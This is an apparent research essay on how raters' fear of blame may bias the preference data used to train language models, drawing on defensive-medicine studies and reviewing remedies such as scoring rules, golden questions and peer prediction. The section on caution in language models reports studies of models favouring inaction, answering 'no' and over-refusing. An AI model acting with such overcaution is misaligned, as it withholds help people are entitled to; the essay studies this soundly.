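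They also used 30,847 judgements from 227 real annotators, many of whom favoured longer answers. Ordinary DPO lengthened the small model's answers by about a third, and the correction removed roughly half of that increase. Nobody knows how much it should have removed, because a longer answer is sometimes better.

The correction doesn't require knowing the average bias because it tends to keep the attribute as common as it was in the starting model. If that model learned from cautious professionals, the corrected model would keep their caution. A designer can set a different target, but can't infer the right one from the votes. The designer must also be able to recognise the attribute. A program can easily detect advice to see a doctor, but such advice is often right, so reducing it everywhere would make some answers worse.

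### Defensive medicine

Medical records test blame avoidance better than rating data does, because the law lets only some patients sue. Defensive medicine is treatment that protects the doctor from legal claims without improving the patient's health. *The Ecology of Defensive Medicine and Malpractice Litigation* distinguishes performing extra tests and procedures from refusing to perform risky ones.

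Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied the US military health system. Active-duty patients cannot sue over negligent care at a military hospital, but they can at a civilian one. Because the two kinds of hospital may differ in other ways, the researchers compared active-duty patients with family members and retirees, who can sue in either case. For example, if treatment in military hospitals cost 8% less for active-duty patients and 3% less for the others, the estimated effect of immunity from lawsuits would be the 5-point difference. They also used the closure of base hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients to places where they could sue.

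Both approaches gave an effect of about 5% on inpatient spending, though the researchers call this evidence suggestive. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that the data covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013, and that patients who could not sue received 22% less diagnostic testing. The researchers found no measurable harm to patients.

This is stronger evidence of a career motive than excess testing would be, because the threat of a lawsuit changed while medical knowledge did not. It does not separate the fear of losing money from the fear of losing a reputation. Military doctors are also more likely to be salaried than other doctors, and active-duty patients are healthier than most people, so the effect may differ elsewhere.

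By these figures, a policy that copied doctors whose patients could sue would order about 28% more tests (1/0.78) than one that copied doctors with immunity, if the patients were otherwise alike. It is unknown whether doctors also favor extra tests in a rating task, where no patient can sue them.

Doctors' own accounts suggest a much larger effect. *Defensive Medicine among Obstetricians and Gynecologists in Tertiary Hospitals* (Asher, Dvir and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 117 Israeli doctors, and 97% felt that concern about lawsuits influenced their daily work. *Defensive medicine practices and attitudes toward malpractice among physicians in Jordan* found that 84% of 211 physicians reported defensive practices, but their average frequency score was only 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. Surveys like these can show that a motive is common without showing that it changes many decisions.

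Surveys may even get the direction of the bias wrong. In the Israeli survey, 87% of the doctors were more likely to offer a caesarean because of legal concerns, even without a clear medical need. One reason, according to *Defensive Medicine in the Management of Cesarean Delivery*, a survey of 168 Italian gynaecologists, is that courts more often fault a missing or late caesarean than poor surgery. Legal immunity should therefore reduce caesareans. Yet *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* (Frakes and Gruber, 2021) found signs that immunity increased them in the military system. Local law, salaries or the fear of surgical complications might explain the difference. A designer who took the sign of the bonus *b* from interviews could double the bias instead of removing it.

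### Caution in language models

If raters reward defensible answers, language models trained on their ratings should be too cautious, at least where inaction is easier to defend. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, studied omission bias, the tendency to prefer inaction even when action has the better result. They found that the models preferred inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, compares several models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas and then describes a second study with 490 people.

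Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could change their decision about the same act. According to 404 Media, the gap between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for four models.

Cheung and colleagues traced both biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. According to PsyPost, they compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed the biases, but the version without that training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. This fits the idea that raters reward caution. But chatbot training also includes example answers, written guidelines and deliberate safety training, and the comparison does not separate their effects from those of the ratings. The tendency to say "no" is particularly hard to explain as copied from human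 judgement, since people barely show it.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test that separates a preference for inaction from a preference for one result. In one of its 218 scenarios, a driver has hit a deer and a friend can kill it to end its suffering. The model is asked in one version whether to tell the friend to go ahead, and in the other whether to stop a friend who is about to do it. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, so it is choosing inaction whatever the result.

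The eight models did this in 6% to 55% of scenarios. These scenarios were unusually hard, as Lee and colleagues had selected them because simulated philosophers disagreed about them. The average rate was 30% on these scenarios and 17% on a random sample from the full set. The errors didn't always favour inaction. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the lowest omission bias, chose action in both versions 23% of the time.

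In all three model families that Lee and colleagues compared, the larger model had less omission bias. The rate for Llama 3.1 was 49% with 8 billion parameters and 11% with 70 billion. If both versions learned from similar labels, raters' preference for inaction would not explain the difference, and the smaller model may be worse at working out the consequences of each answer. Lee and colleagues warn that training may have differed between the models, and they did not study how training affects the bias.

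Some of the measured bias may come from the test format. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's moral judgements. Lee and colleagues found that omission bias fell on average when models reasoned before answering, and rose when they gave a tentative answer before arguing against it.

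Deliberate safety training is the simplest alternative explanation for excessive caution. A developer's guidelines may tell raters to prefer responses that refuse some requests and recommend professional help, and a rater who follows them is serving the developer's stated objective. The guidelines may reflect the company's fear of lawsuits, but that motive is the company's, so changing how it treats raters would not reduce the caution.

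None of these studies shows a career motive in raters. An experiment could look for one by giving the same raters the same guideline and similar comparisons, and varying whether the requester can trace each label to its rater. If raters favoured caution more when their labels were traceable, and a model trained on those labels was more cautious than one trained on the untraceable labels, deliberate safety training could not explain the difference.

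### Judging the decision before the result

An organisation could also reduce the bias before it reaches the data by having evaluators grade each decision before they learn how it turned out. A bad result could not then lower the grade, which would remove the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found. However, no study appears to have tested whether experts make better decisions when they know that evaluators will judge them this way.

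Evaluators who judge a decision before seeing its result may rely more on custom. In the earlier example of two managers, an employer who judged before the result would think the second manager 60% likely to be able if the two agreed and 33% likely if they differed. A manager who is very sure of being right can gain by dissenting if the employer waits for the result, but not if the employer judges before it. Evaluators therefore need to see the reasons for a decision and to have a standard other than common practice, such as a win-probability model for fourth-down decisions.

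### Anonymity and legal protection

Experts have less reason to choose the defensible answer if nobody can trace it to them. The military data suggest that legal protection can change professional behaviour, but the evidence on anonymity is weaker. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) studied annotators who reflected on how their own backgrounds shaped their labels, and its interviews suggest that anonymity helped some of them engage more deeply. One was uncomfortable about sharing personal information until the recruitment platform's privacy rules reassured her. The interviews do not show that anonymous labels are more accurate.

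Protecting people from consequences may also make them less careful. A rater nobody can identify can click at random without penalty, and a patient who cannot sue loses a remedy for real negligence. A requester could give each rater a lasting pseudonym and check for random clicking without linking labels to a name. These checks should use comparisons whose correct answers have been verified, because checking against the majority would bring back the pressure to conform.

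Ordinary votes alone can't determine the average bias. Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating it from a few judgements by annotators known to be unbiased, and a small group of raters protected from blame could provide these. In the example, protected raters would choose the direct answer 73% of the time and ordinary raters 27%. The difference in log odds is 2, which equals the bonus. With 200 protected judgements and a large ordinary sample, the designer could estimate the bonus to within about 0.3. This assumes that protection removes the whole bonus and that the two groups are otherwise alike. Experts with an ingrained habit of caution would still give cautious labels even when nobody could blame them.

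### Paying for accuracy

When a result will eventually be known, a requester can pay for accurate probabilities. Under the quadratic scoring rule, an expert who reports probability *p* receives

S × [1 − (result − p)²]

where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and *S* sets the size of the payment. An expert who believes the probability is *q* loses S(p − q)² on average by reporting *p*, so honesty pays best if money is the only concern.

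A career motive changes the calculation. Suppose a coach's reputation gains *m* for each unit by which the coach understates the chance that a fourth-down attempt will work. The best report is then

p = q − m / (2S)

If the coach believes the chance is 50% and *m* is 0.1, the coach reports 45% when *S* is 1 and 49.5% when *S* is 10. A small payment therefore reduces the bias without removing it. The payment can also give a coach who has forecast failure a new reason to want the attempt to fail, because the coach earns more if it does.

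Preference labels often can't be checked against a later outcome, so requesters may include golden questions, whose answers they consider known. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes an experiment in which 90 annotators could earn a bonus by answering all of these questions correctly. The results suggest that golden questions drawn from real comparisons distinguished careful annotators better than questions that stated which answer to pick. But the researchers chose questions on which an existing reward model was more than 99.99% certain. If that model favoured defensible answers, the bonus would reward annotators for agreeing with its bias. Golden questions with independently verified answers, including some where the less defensible answer is right, would avoid this.

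Peer prediction pays raters according to how well their reports correlate with those of others, so it needs no known answers. A simple version pays for agreement on the same comparison and subtracts agreement between reports on different comparisons. Raters who always choose the answer on the left earn nothing, because they agree just as often on different comparisons as on the same one.

Raters can still report which answer is more defensible instead of which is better. Suppose two raters agree 61% of the time when they judge quality and 90% of the time when they judge defensibility, and would agree half the time by chance. If they are paid for agreement above chance, they earn 0.11 per comparison for judging quality and 0.40 for judging defensibility. They therefore earn more than three times as much for a shared bias as for the honest information the method was meant to reward.

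Job insecurity weakens peer prediction in another way. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual guarantee is that honesty gives the highest average score, which assumes that a rater values every extra point equally. A rater who would lose their job for scoring below a certain threshold may prefer a safer strategy with a lower average. They propose a stricter standard, under which honesty must be at least as likely as any other strategy to reach any given score, and find that no existing method naturally meets it without strong assumptions.

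Better pay may also have little effect. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people who corrected labels suggested by AI and found that payments for top performers did not meaningfully change the quality of the work. According to *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), very high pay can even do harm because it attracts spammers, which forces attentive workers to rush to get tasks before they run out.

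### Asking a different question

A designer can also change what the label means by changing the question. A doctor asked which answer they would give may imagine having to justify it. Asking which answer would leave the patient better off directs the doctor's attention to the task. Similarly, a designer can ask a coach to estimate the chance that an attempt will work instead of asking for a decision. Direct evidence that this reduces career bias is lacking. *BeaverTails* found that breaking its standards into yes-or-no questions helped annotators understand what the researchers wanted, but a rater can understand that and still give a worse judgement of the answer.

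The right wording depends on whose judgement the designer wants. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' judgement from those who supply evidence and those who have their own authority. Dropping a rater for unexpected answers makes sense if the rater's job is to apply the designers' standard, but those answers may be the most useful ones if the job is to supply evidence about which answer works.

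Changing the question may introduce a new bias, since raters who depend on the requester may guess which answer the new wording is meant to produce. Professionals may also recommend bolder actions than they would take if they faced the consequences. Some of their usual caution may reflect risks that the question omits.

Asking both questions would at least show how much the wording matters. Suppose 27% of raters would give the direct answer themselves, but 60% think it would serve the patient better. The log odds differ by 1.4, so if the true bonus is 2, the new question has removed about 70% of it. But the designer would not know the true bonus, and could not tell whether the raters had become more honest or had worked out what the designer hoped to hear.
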